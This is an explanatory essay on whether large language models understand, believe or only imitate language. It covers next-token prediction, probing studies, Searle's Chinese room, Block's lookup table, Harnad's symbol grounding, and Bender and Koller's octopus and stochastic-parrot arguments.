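# Do language models understand, believe or only imitate? Stochastic parrots, simulators and the argument over meaning

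## How language models work, and the older arguments about machine understanding

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. By repeating this step, it can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Its prose reads as if the writer understood the subject and meant what they wrote. Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone or anything actually understands the subject and means the words.

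The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues hold that a system trained on text alone has no access to meaning, and in 2021 they called such systems "stochastic parrots". Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, argues instead that predicting text does not produce an adequate model of the world. The pseudonymous writer Janus and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan describe the model as a simulator of characters, and warn against confusing it with the characters it simulates. Others think that models do understand and hold beliefs. Much of this disagreement is older than these systems. Between 1980 and 1990, when the programs under discussion could do little more than answer questions about a visit to a restaurant, two philosophers and a psychologist set out three arguments that people still use.

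### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. The fragments need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

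Take the unfinished sentence "The boy ate the", which comes from a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*. A model might return something like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| apple | 0.20 |
| cake | 0.12 |
| whole | 0.08 |
| fish | 0.05 |
| last | 0.05 |
| all other tokens together | 0.50 |

To write, the system draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Earlier text changes these probabilities. If "The boy was allergic to fruit" comes first, a good model will give "apple" a much lower probability. Much of the present dispute is about what has to happen inside a program for it to make such adjustments reliably.

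The model learns these probabilities in pretraining. Developers feed it a large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and have it predict each next token. If the next token is "apple" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.20, about 1.6. At a probability of 0.40, the penalty would have been about 0.9. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The model's predictions are checked only against the next token in the text, and nobody labels the text with meanings or marks its statements as true or false.

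Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might continue with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it treats the request as text from a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, replied in simple words that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

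Developers call the further training post-training. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. OpenAI then adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored well with the second model. The raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI thought of the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining.

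That percentage comes from one 2022 model, and it would be a mistake to apply it to current systems. Developers have since added post-training in which a program checks the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe rewards of +1 or −1 that depend, for example, on whether code compiles or a solution to a mathematical problem is correct. "It predicts the next token" still describes the form of the output, but it is an incomplete description of what the training selected for, because this training favours tokens that lead to a right answer, whether or not a person would have been likely to write them.

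Most systems in use in 2026 have gone through post-training, take images as well as text, and act through tools. Software converts an image into tokens, which the model processes alongside the words. Ordinary code around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, runs a web search or a program when the model outputs a request for one, then feeds the result back in as new input. Anthropic's page on its model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a system that reads images and PDFs and runs machine-learning experiments, checking the effect of each change. Some of the best-known arguments about language models concern systems that had only text, so it matters which kind of system an argument is about.

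### Looking inside a model

The model turns each token of the incoming text into a long list of numbers. It revises the list in a series of layers, mixing in information from earlier tokens, before it produces its probabilities. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat". Its numbers may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and the animal features can drop out if "baseball" came earlier. Researchers can record all of this activity exactly, and they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular piece of information in it. In a 2024 experiment that Keller and Eisenmann report, Lennart Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, and trained a probe on the activity in its middle layers. The probe told true from false with 94% accuracy on statements it had not seen.

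A result like this shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Tree rings record past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that record. The researchers trained the probe, and the model's later layers may ignore the pattern the probe finds. A model can produce a false sentence even when a probe of its middle layers classifies the sentence as false. Keller and Eisenmann take the probe result to mean that the model determines whether a statement is true, but a probe alone can't show that.

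Researchers use interventions to test whether a model relies on a pattern in its internal activity. They edit the pattern and see whether the output changes as predicted. Keller and Eisenmann describe work that traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that Dallas is in. The internal activity appears to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If a researcher replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California and the answer changed to Sacramento, that would show the model was relying on that pattern. If the answer stayed Austin, either the model wasn't using the pattern or it has another route to the answer.

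### Meaning, understanding, belief and consciousness

In everyday conversation, people mix up four questions: whether a system's text means anything, whether the system understands the text, whether it believes what the text says, and whether it is conscious.

Whether a model's text has meaning, whether the model understands or believes it, and whether the model is conscious are questions that can have different answers. A book contains meaningful sentences without understanding them. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, says the meaning of such symbols derives from the meanings in readers' heads. A model's text could likewise be meaningful to a reader even if the model understood none of it. Understanding also differs from belief, since anyone can understand the sentence "the Moon is hollow" without believing it. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats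 can be said to have beliefs, and a person could agree with that without supposing that a thermostat feels anything. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quotes McCarthy's remark as an absurdity and holds that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is thereby refuted. Theories of belief differ widely on how much a state has to do to count as a belief.

Keller and Eisenmann point out that "understanding" has no agreed definition either. They cite a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues (2026) that separates ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if it performs well enough, from model-based accounts, on which it also needs suitable internal representations. Since a machine can meet the standard of one account but not the other, some, but not all, disagreements about whether models understand are about which account to use.

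Functionalism is the view that what a state does makes it a belief or a pain, regardless of what it is made of. The philosopher Ned Block puts this in terms of causal roles in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In an illustration he uses elsewhere, pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and action to separate the damaged part of the body from whatever seems to be damaging it. On the functionalist view, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

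People sometimes confuse functionalism with behaviourism, the view that having a mind means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists also require the right internal states between input and output. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that, from a functionalist standpoint, behaviourism is too liberal because it ascribes minds to things that have none. Functionalism rules out the objection that machines cannot understand because they are made of the wrong material, but one still has to look inside a particular machine to find out whether its states play the right roles.

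### Searle's Chinese room

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants could print the right answer.

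Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first purely by shape. Then he receives a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to pass back out. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers and the English rules a program. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Yet he has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding, and that a computer with only the program understands no more of the Chinese than he does. He accepts that understanding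 comes in degrees (his French is better than his German), but denies that the computer has any.

The systems reply is the objection that has worried people most. It holds that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule books, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the example leads us to look at the wrong agent.

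Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Some defenders reply that the man then contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle says the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if processing information according to a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

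The memorising step is weaker than Searle thinks. Even if the man does not understand Chinese, some part of him might, just as his heart might weigh 300 grams although he does not. Searle's argument therefore depends on his assertion that the Chinese subsystem knows nothing about hamburgers, and a defender of the systems reply will say that this is the point in dispute. Searle makes the same complaint about the systems reply. He says the only reason to suppose that something in the man understands Chinese is that it passes the behavioural test, and the argument was about whether passing that test is enough. Neither side has a premise here that the other would accept, which is probably why the exchange has gone on for so long.

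Another reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and to him they are just more squiggles. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation and needs causal relations with the world.

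Searle claims that symbol manipulation by itself has "only a syntax but no semantics". If his argument works, running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, however good the program or its answers. The argument would also refute any version of functionalism that identifies mental states with the steps of a program. It leaves open whether machines can think. Searle says they obviously can, because human beings are such machines, and he treats it as an empirical question whether materials other than nerve tissue could produce the same effects.

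### Block's lookup table

Searle granted that people would be right to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide enough range and they knew nothing about how it worked inside. A year later, Block described a machine that anyone would stop crediting with a mind once they learned how it worked.

Block starts from the best behaviourist definition he can construct, on which a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. Two parties can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Although that number is enormous, a large and clever team with unlimited time and money could in principle list every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep those contributions consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine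 stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can do this for any hour of conversation, but Block credits it with only "the intelligence of a toaster".

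The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. By Block's rough figures, there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's talk takes about a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. A behaviourist might then redefine intelligence as responding sensibly *without* an explosive search through possibilities. Block replies, rightly it seems, that anyone who says this has put a condition on the internal processing, and so has conceded that what happens inside the machine matters.

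Block also answers the objection that his reasoning would rule out intelligence in any machine, since people design them all. He argues that a machine given general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child does even though the parents contributed to it. But when the table-searching machine produces a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He doesn't require a machine to work as humans do, and says Martians with quite different mental machinery could be fully intelligent.

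If Block is right, a system could respond sensibly in every possible conversation and still not be intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how it produces its answers. This conclusion is narrower than Searle's, since it rules out one way of producing answers but leaves room for intelligent programs. A functionalist can accept it, because a lookup table lacks the interacting states that functionalists require. Block says the table lacks "richness" of information processing, but admits that he cannot spell out what this means. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

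The size of the table does matter for the more practical question of whether good conversation is *evidence* of intelligence. No one can build the full table, so a system that converses well for an hour must be doing something else. Block warns against relying too heavily on this argument. People misread, get bored and ramble, so he thinks a much smaller table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as most people would.

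### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad treated the Chinese room as one example of a more general difficulty and asked what would remove it. He was considering systems that manipulate arbitrary symbols using explicit rules about their shapes. People can interpret the symbols as standing for things, but that meaning comes from the people. The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols' meaning could instead be intrinsic to the system.

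Harnad illustrates the symbol grounding problem with a Chinese dictionary whose definitions are also in Chinese. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Each string of meaningless symbols you looked up would lead only to more meaningless symbols. Harnad calls this version difficult but not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from material not much better, because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world the texts described. In the other version, you have to learn Chinese as your *first* language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a system made only of symbols is in the same position.

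Harnad's solution is to build meanings up from the senses. The system would first form "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensory surfaces, and which let it judge how alike two horses look. It would then derive "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything one might confuse with them. The word "horse" attaches to such a category. After that, the system can learn new words from descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z", because Y and Z already have meanings built from the senses. Harnad proposed neural networks as a natural mechanism for learning the features. He thought it would not work to finish a symbol-manipulating program first and plug in a camera afterwards, because connecting symbols to the right things in the world is most of what cognition involves.

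If Harnad is right, a system whose symbols connect only to other symbols has no meanings of its own, even if it writes well. He thought connecting the symbols to the world could fix this, whereas Searle held that symbols arriving from a camera are still just symbols. It is unclear how far Harnad's argument applies to language models. They are neural networks, which by his reckoning did not meet all eight of his conditions for a symbol system. But they learn from text, which is richer than a dictionary but still made of symbols. Thirty years later, Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and has only the messages to learn from, which puts it in much the same position as Harnad's student.

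## Bender and colleagues: text without meaning

The octopus comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller about how researchers describe their own systems. Articles on language models such as BERT and GPT-2 had begun to say that the models "understand" or "comprehend" text, and a Google blog post advertised BERT's ability to understand the intent behind a search. Bender and Koller replied that such descriptions confuse the form of language with its meaning. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it processes or how its designers build it.

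### The argument from form

People speak and write to get something across, such as a fact, a request or a greeting. Bender and Koller call this the communicative intent and use it to define meaning. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, the set of pairs (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, one pair joins the words "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. Intents are always about something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world.

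Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Meaning is the relation M between expressions and communicative intents.
2. To understand an expression is to retrieve the intent behind it.
3. A language model's training data contain expressions but no intents.
4. Data that contain only expressions do not carry enough information to learn how expressions relate to intents.
5. So a system trained only on such data cannot learn M, and cannot understand language.

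Bender and Koller distinguish M from *conventional* meaning, which is what an expression contributes every time someone uses it. In an example they borrow, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The name conventionally refers to a French emperor, but the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat. A speaker chooses words whose conventional meaning suits the purpose, and the listener combines that meaning with knowledge of the situation to work out what the speaker wants. Conventional meaning is also a relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings. Bender and Koller hold that a system can't learn C from text either, because standing meanings have to connect with the world, for example through some way of testing whether a sentence is true.

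Searle allowed that the man in the Chinese room might give perfect answers without understanding them. Bender and Koller doubt that a system trained only on form could answer that well. They predict that it would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it cannot connect what it writes to the world. This prediction about behaviour could turn out false even if their definition of meaning is a good one.

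### The octopus and the Java programs

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

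O passes as B while A sends small talk about her day. People exchange such messages mostly for company, so a reply only has to sound like B and fit the earlier conversation.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how to improve it. O has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not pick either out of a pile of objects. But it has noticed that these words turn up in the same sorts of sentences as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller this is only because A reads meaning into the reply.

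Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think O would fail, because a useful answer requires knowing which things the words stand for and some creative thinking. The bear eats A, who they say would otherwise have now discovered the deception.

When they presented the paper, some listeners objected that the real B might know nothing about bears either. Bender replied in the conference's online chat that the point was to show what is missing from O's input, and that it mattered less whether O could fool A in a particular situation. Julian Michael quotes her reply in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the debate.

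A further thought experiment replaces English with the programming language Java, where meaning is simpler. The meaning of a Java program is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Testers then ask it to run a program and report the result. In a companion case, a model learns from English text and, separately, from many unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculously unfair, and they explain that this is because the training data lack what the tests demand.

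They also reject the idea that children learn language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. English-learning infants picked up distinctions between Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Children seem to need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. These findings are good evidence about children but much weaker evidence about machines, because a system that processes trillions of tokens may learn things from text that no toddler could.

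### Objections they answered

Bender and Koller answer objections that kept coming up during eighteen months of discussion with colleagues. One was that the web must contain enough text for a system to learn meaning. They reply that the quantity is irrelevant, since O can listen for as long as it likes. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This answer works only if memorising is the sole alternative to learning meaning, as it was for Block's table-searching machine. A system might instead generalise from the text it has seen, and whether it could do so well enough is disputed.

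Other colleagues pointed out that BERT had improved results on tasks that seem to involve meaning. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has learned something useful, which they call an incomplete reflection of meaning. For instance, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and a model can learn that pattern. They also cite experiments in which BERT's scores collapsed once researchers removed accidental clues from the tests.

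Some programs have learned to translate between two languages after training only on separate texts in each. Bender and Koller say that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. That may be true, but if they can always say this about a task after a system succeeds at it, no success can count against their conclusion.

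Bender and Koller's most important concession is that a system could learn some meaning from training data that contain more than text alone. Their examples are text paired with photographs, dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded, and datasets in which people have marked one sentence as following from another. How much the system could learn would depend on how fully the data represent communicative intent.

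Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems trained only to predict text, which greatly limits what it covers today. It applies to base models like GPT-2 and GPT-3, but applying it to an assistant of 2026 takes further argument. The rankings that people supply in post-training come close to a dialogue with a record of success, and most current systems also process images. Extending the claim to these systems requires showing that rankings and images supply too little information about what people mean.

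### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which asked whether language models had become too big. Much of the paper is about the energy needed to train them and about training data that over-represent the views of people with the most power. Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), and Google fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell in February 2021.

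Bender and colleagues apply the 2020 paper's conclusion to research policy. BERT had beaten earlier systems on several tests designed to measure language understanding, and researchers were putting a lot of work into getting similar results. Bender and colleagues argue that language models have no access to meaning, so a model that passes such a test has cheated. They ask whether the field has been "led down the garden path" and recommend putting more effort into finding out how machines do the tasks.

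Bender and colleagues then explain why a model's text seems meaningful. In one of their examples, GPT-3 wrote questions and answers about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, with a detailed account of its leader's career. They call the text only *seemingly* coherent, because "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder". When two people talk, each keeps track of what the other knows, believes and wants. Readers do something similar with a stranger's writing, building a partial picture of the writer without trying to, and they do the same with a model's text. If nobody meant anything by the text, the implicit meaning readers find in it is an illusion that comes from their own skill with language.

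This leads to the famous definition. A language model, they write, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It uses probabilities about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

In the same passage, Bender and colleagues make the stronger claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine can't do so. This may be a good reason to deny that the model has communicative intent, but it doesn't show that the model contains no representation of the world. A system could acquire one because it helps predict text, and the only way to find out whether it has is to look inside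 it.

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues say that steering a language model's output isn't the same as communicative intent. Developers can build a model into a larger system that steers its output towards a certain topic or style, and someone might say that this gives the output a purpose. For Bender and colleagues, one way to tell steering from intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

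Accountability also connects the paper's theory of meaning to its warnings about harm. People tend to take fluent text as the words of someone who will answer for it. A racist sentence from a model can therefore hurt or persuade readers much as a person's would, and extremists could use a model to fill a message board with apparent supporters. Fluency can also hide mistakes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew, a translation someone might have checked if it had been less fluent.

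These warnings are persuasive, but they don't depend on the paper's theory of meaning, so one can accept them and still think that models understand language. The arrest happened because a translation was wrong but fluent, and a reader trusted it. A human translator who understands both languages could make the same mistake. Likewise, extremists could fill a message board with a model's text whether or not the model understood it. The argument about harm requires only that models make errors and reproduce prejudices, that readers trust fluent prose, and that nobody is accountable for the result.

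### Whether the definition settles the matter

Bender and Koller define meaning by intent and observe that text files contain no intents. Their definition leaves open whether a learner could work out those intents, or most of what matters about them, from the text people produced to express them, so it isn't quite fair to say they win by definition.

Statistical programs can often infer things that their data don't show directly. Suppose a record lists only whether a neighbour left home with an umbrella each day. A hidden Markov model, a program that infers hidden states from a sequence of observations, could find that the days fall into two types, that days of the same type tend to come in runs, and that umbrellas are common on days of one type. It would have learned a good deal about the weather without observing it. The record wouldn't show that the days with many umbrellas are the rainy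 ones, but someone could establish that by looking out of the window once.

Michael applies this to the octopus. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. O then climbs ashore, and A shows it what the two ends of each scale look like. O can now pick out lavender without ever having seen anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender herself said in the conference chat that once a learner has a "toe hold", it could in principle learn a lot from the patterns in language.

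If that is right, the claim is too sweeping. The hidden Markov model does have some help, because its programmer built in the assumption that there are only a few hidden states, which Michael admits is a strong assumption. But every learning system has some built-in assumptions. The question then is how much contact with the world a learner needs before it can learn the rest from text, and we can't answer that from the definition of meaning.

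Another objection to the definition is that much meaning doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Suppose a model prints "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The conventions of English determine what that sentence means, and it is true even if nobody meant anything by it. A reader who took it to be about Sydney would have misread it, so its meaning doesn't depend only on the reader. Bender and Koller's own relation C allows for this, since it pairs expressions with standing meanings regardless of who produced them on a given occasion. They can still deny that the model has *learned* C, but it is misleading to call the model's text meaningless when any English speaker can find out whether it is true.

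The 2020 and 2021 papers also focus on different roles. The 2020 paper defines understanding as retrieving someone else's intent, which is what a listener does, while the 2021 paper is mostly about the model as a speaker with no intent of its own. A system could succeed as a listener even if it fails as a speaker. If someone asks an assistant to make a letter "less stiff" and it returns a warmer version, it has apparently retrieved what the person wanted, whether or not it intends anything by its reply. One could insist that real retrieval needs something more, but the definition doesn't specify what.

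Michael ends up more sympathetic to Bender and Koller than these objections suggest. He thinks their real concern is how a system arrives at its answers, and he adds his own argument about facts. What the world is like, what encyclopedias report, what most people believe and what American schools teach overlap heavily but aren't the same, and it isn't evident why training a model to predict text would lead it to treat the truth differently from the rest. This is a serious difficulty for using a base model as a source of facts. Researchers can investigate whether a model distinguishes the truth, and the probe that separated true statements from false ones inside Llama-3-8B is some evidence that at least one model does.

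### Arithmetic, bears and unit tests

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 by asking it to continue the words "Three plus five equals". One continuation gave seven, another gave six, and a third turned into dialogue from a story. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM" (language model). They also asked it for help with the bear. Its replies included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. Bender and Koller attributed this to GPT-2 not knowing what the words meant.

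The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, which was also a pure language model. It got the arithmetic right and, after some further prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Models now do research mathematics at expert level, but they have had a lot of post-training, so GPT-3's simple sums test Bender and Koller's claim more directly.

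The arithmetic result is stronger evidence against Bender and Koller than the bear result. They argued that GPT-2 failed at arithmetic because the task requires interpreting words in a world outside language, the world of numbers. If a text-only model can do arithmetic, then either the text contained enough of that world or the task never required access to it, and both possibilities undermine their explanation. In the bear case, GPT-3 had probably processed official advice on bears, and Michael points out that recalling it is very different from inventing a weapon out of sticks. He also thinks the amount of coaxing shows that GPT-3 was not much of a conversational partner.

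But Michael finds a fault in the original tests too. A base model continues web text, and web text is often false or silly. People are more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk", because nobody needs telling that pigs walk. A story about a man with a bear and some sticks could easily turn into a joke. So GPT-2's bad advice doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge to give better advice, although a model that weak probably did.

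The Java example has also become less convincing. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which programmers state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller themselves conceded that a system might learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Michael replies that this wouldn't be necessary. A typical test begins with `assertEquals(f(x),` followed by the value f should return for x. To predict that value reliably, a model has to work out what f does to x, so ordinary training already includes some practice in running programs.

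Michael seems to be right about this. The thought experiment's conclusion might hold if one removed every test, comment and worked example from the text, but nobody trains language models on text like that. In real text, people often write down a question with its answer, or an action with its result.

None of this refutes the in-principle claim. Bender and Koller say that *some* sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system trained only on form, and nobody can rule that out by listing tests that a system has passed. A text-only system also cannot point to a coconut, since it cannot receive an image of one. This version of the claim is safe from refutation because it is trivial. The paper was important because it made a stronger claim, that specific, ordinary uses of language would stay out of reach without grounding, and its clearest example of such a use was wrong.

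### Claims that share the label

People who call a language model a stochastic parrot may mean quite different things, and evidence against one of these claims often does not count against the others.

Some mean that the model only recombines word sequences it has seen, according to how often they occurred together. This is a fair description of older systems called n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Bender and colleagues knew that newer models work differently, although their phrase about stitching fits the older ones better. This account is false of modern models. By Block's rough figure, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. Ten trillion tokens could contain at most about 5 × 10^11 sentences of that length, which is fewer than one in a thousand. A model that deals sensibly with most of the others must be generalising. This doesn't show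 that it understands them, but it rules out the simplest explanation of how it works.

Others mean that a model's abilities are brittle, because training has given it surface patterns that happen to work on familiar material and will fail once the material changes. BERT did fail in this way on some tests. This claim is about particular models and tasks, so it can be true of one system and false of its successor, and it gives no reason to think that text alone cannot teach meaning. It has also become harder to defend as models have improved.

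A third group says the model doesn't reason, even when its answers are correct. Whether this can be tested depends on what they mean by reasoning. If they mean drawing the right conclusions and changing them when the premises change, researchers can test for that. If they mean a certain kind of internal process, researchers can look for it, provided someone says what it is. But some people would deny that a machine reasons no matter what any experiment found.

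The claim most likely to last is that nobody is answerable for what a model writes. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless takes responsibility for that judgement and may have to defend it later. A model cannot be held responsible in this way, by losing a licence for example, and better performance would not change that. This is a good reason for institutions to be careful about where they let models speak for them.

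But accountability is a poor test of understanding, and the footnote relies on it too heavily. If a new law made an airline accountable for the truth of everything its chatbot tells customers, the chatbot would still be the same program and would understand no more or less than before. Conversely, a two-year-old who says "more juice" plainly means something by it, though nobody holds two-year-olds accountable for the truth of what they say. Accountability has more to do with whether an utterance counts as a promise or an assertion, which is partly up to the people who receive it.

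### Bender's position in 2026

Bender has not softened her view as models have improved. In an interview published in February 2026, she told El País that language models only manipulate form and imitate the way people use language in many contexts. The month before, in an encyclopedia-style article in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she described claims to have achieved general "natural language understanding" as widespread and unsupported. She also argued that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, because people have built separate systems for protein folding, chess, translation and chat. That is true of protein folding, but a single language model can now both translate and chat.

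Much of her recent work is about vocabulary. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to saying that a chatbot answers questions, makes mistakes or lies, because these words imply that it can and wants to communicate. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood anything. Bender and Inie want people to describe what a system is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", to keep attention on the person using it.

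McDermott's advice is sound. We can't tell whether a program understands from what it is called, whether that is "UNDERSTAND", a text-extruding machine or G0034. McDermott allowed that G0034 might turn out to implement some part of understanding. Bender and Inie are less open to this, writing that "even the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent.

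In another interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, Bender said that readers imagine a mind behind the text because human writers draw on context and knowledge, but that there is no mind behind a language model's text. She said companies encourage the illusion by making their systems write "I" and show the moving dots that appear when a friend is typing. Anthropic employs a philosopher to work on its model Claude, which Bender dismissed as interactive fiction in which the philosopher tells herself a story and the machine remixes text. She also said that companies hire people to write dialogues and possible replies for their systems, and gave this as a reason the systems sound human. It also means that developers no longer rely only on text that people wrote for other purposes.

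The role of evidence in Bender's position has changed since 2020. Michael reports that, during the discussion of the octopus paper, Koller said unrestricted communication would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form. A sufficiently good system could have counted against that prediction. Bender now holds that even flawless performance wouldn't establish intelligence, which is much closer to what Searle and Block thought. They may have been right, but both fully described how their imaginary machines worked before concluding that nothing in them understood. Nobody can yet describe a language model that fully, and Bender and colleagues' account, in which the model stitches forms together by probability, leaves out most of what researchers would need to know.

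## LeCun: predicting text is not modelling the world

Unlike Bender, Yann LeCun is willing to call a machine intelligent. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He doubts that language models will reach that level, because they learn from text by predicting the next token, and he thinks both the material and the method are wrong.

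LeCun also credits language models with more understanding than Bender does. In 2022, after a Google engineer declared the chatbot LaMDA a person, LeCun and his New York University colleague, the philosopher Jacob Browning, wrote in *AI and the limits of language* that learning to predict text brings "some genuine understanding". They argued that a puzzle has only a few right answers and countless wrong ones, so a system that regularly predicts a right one has to learn skills such as explaining a joke or solving a word problem. They saw little point in refusing to call this understanding.

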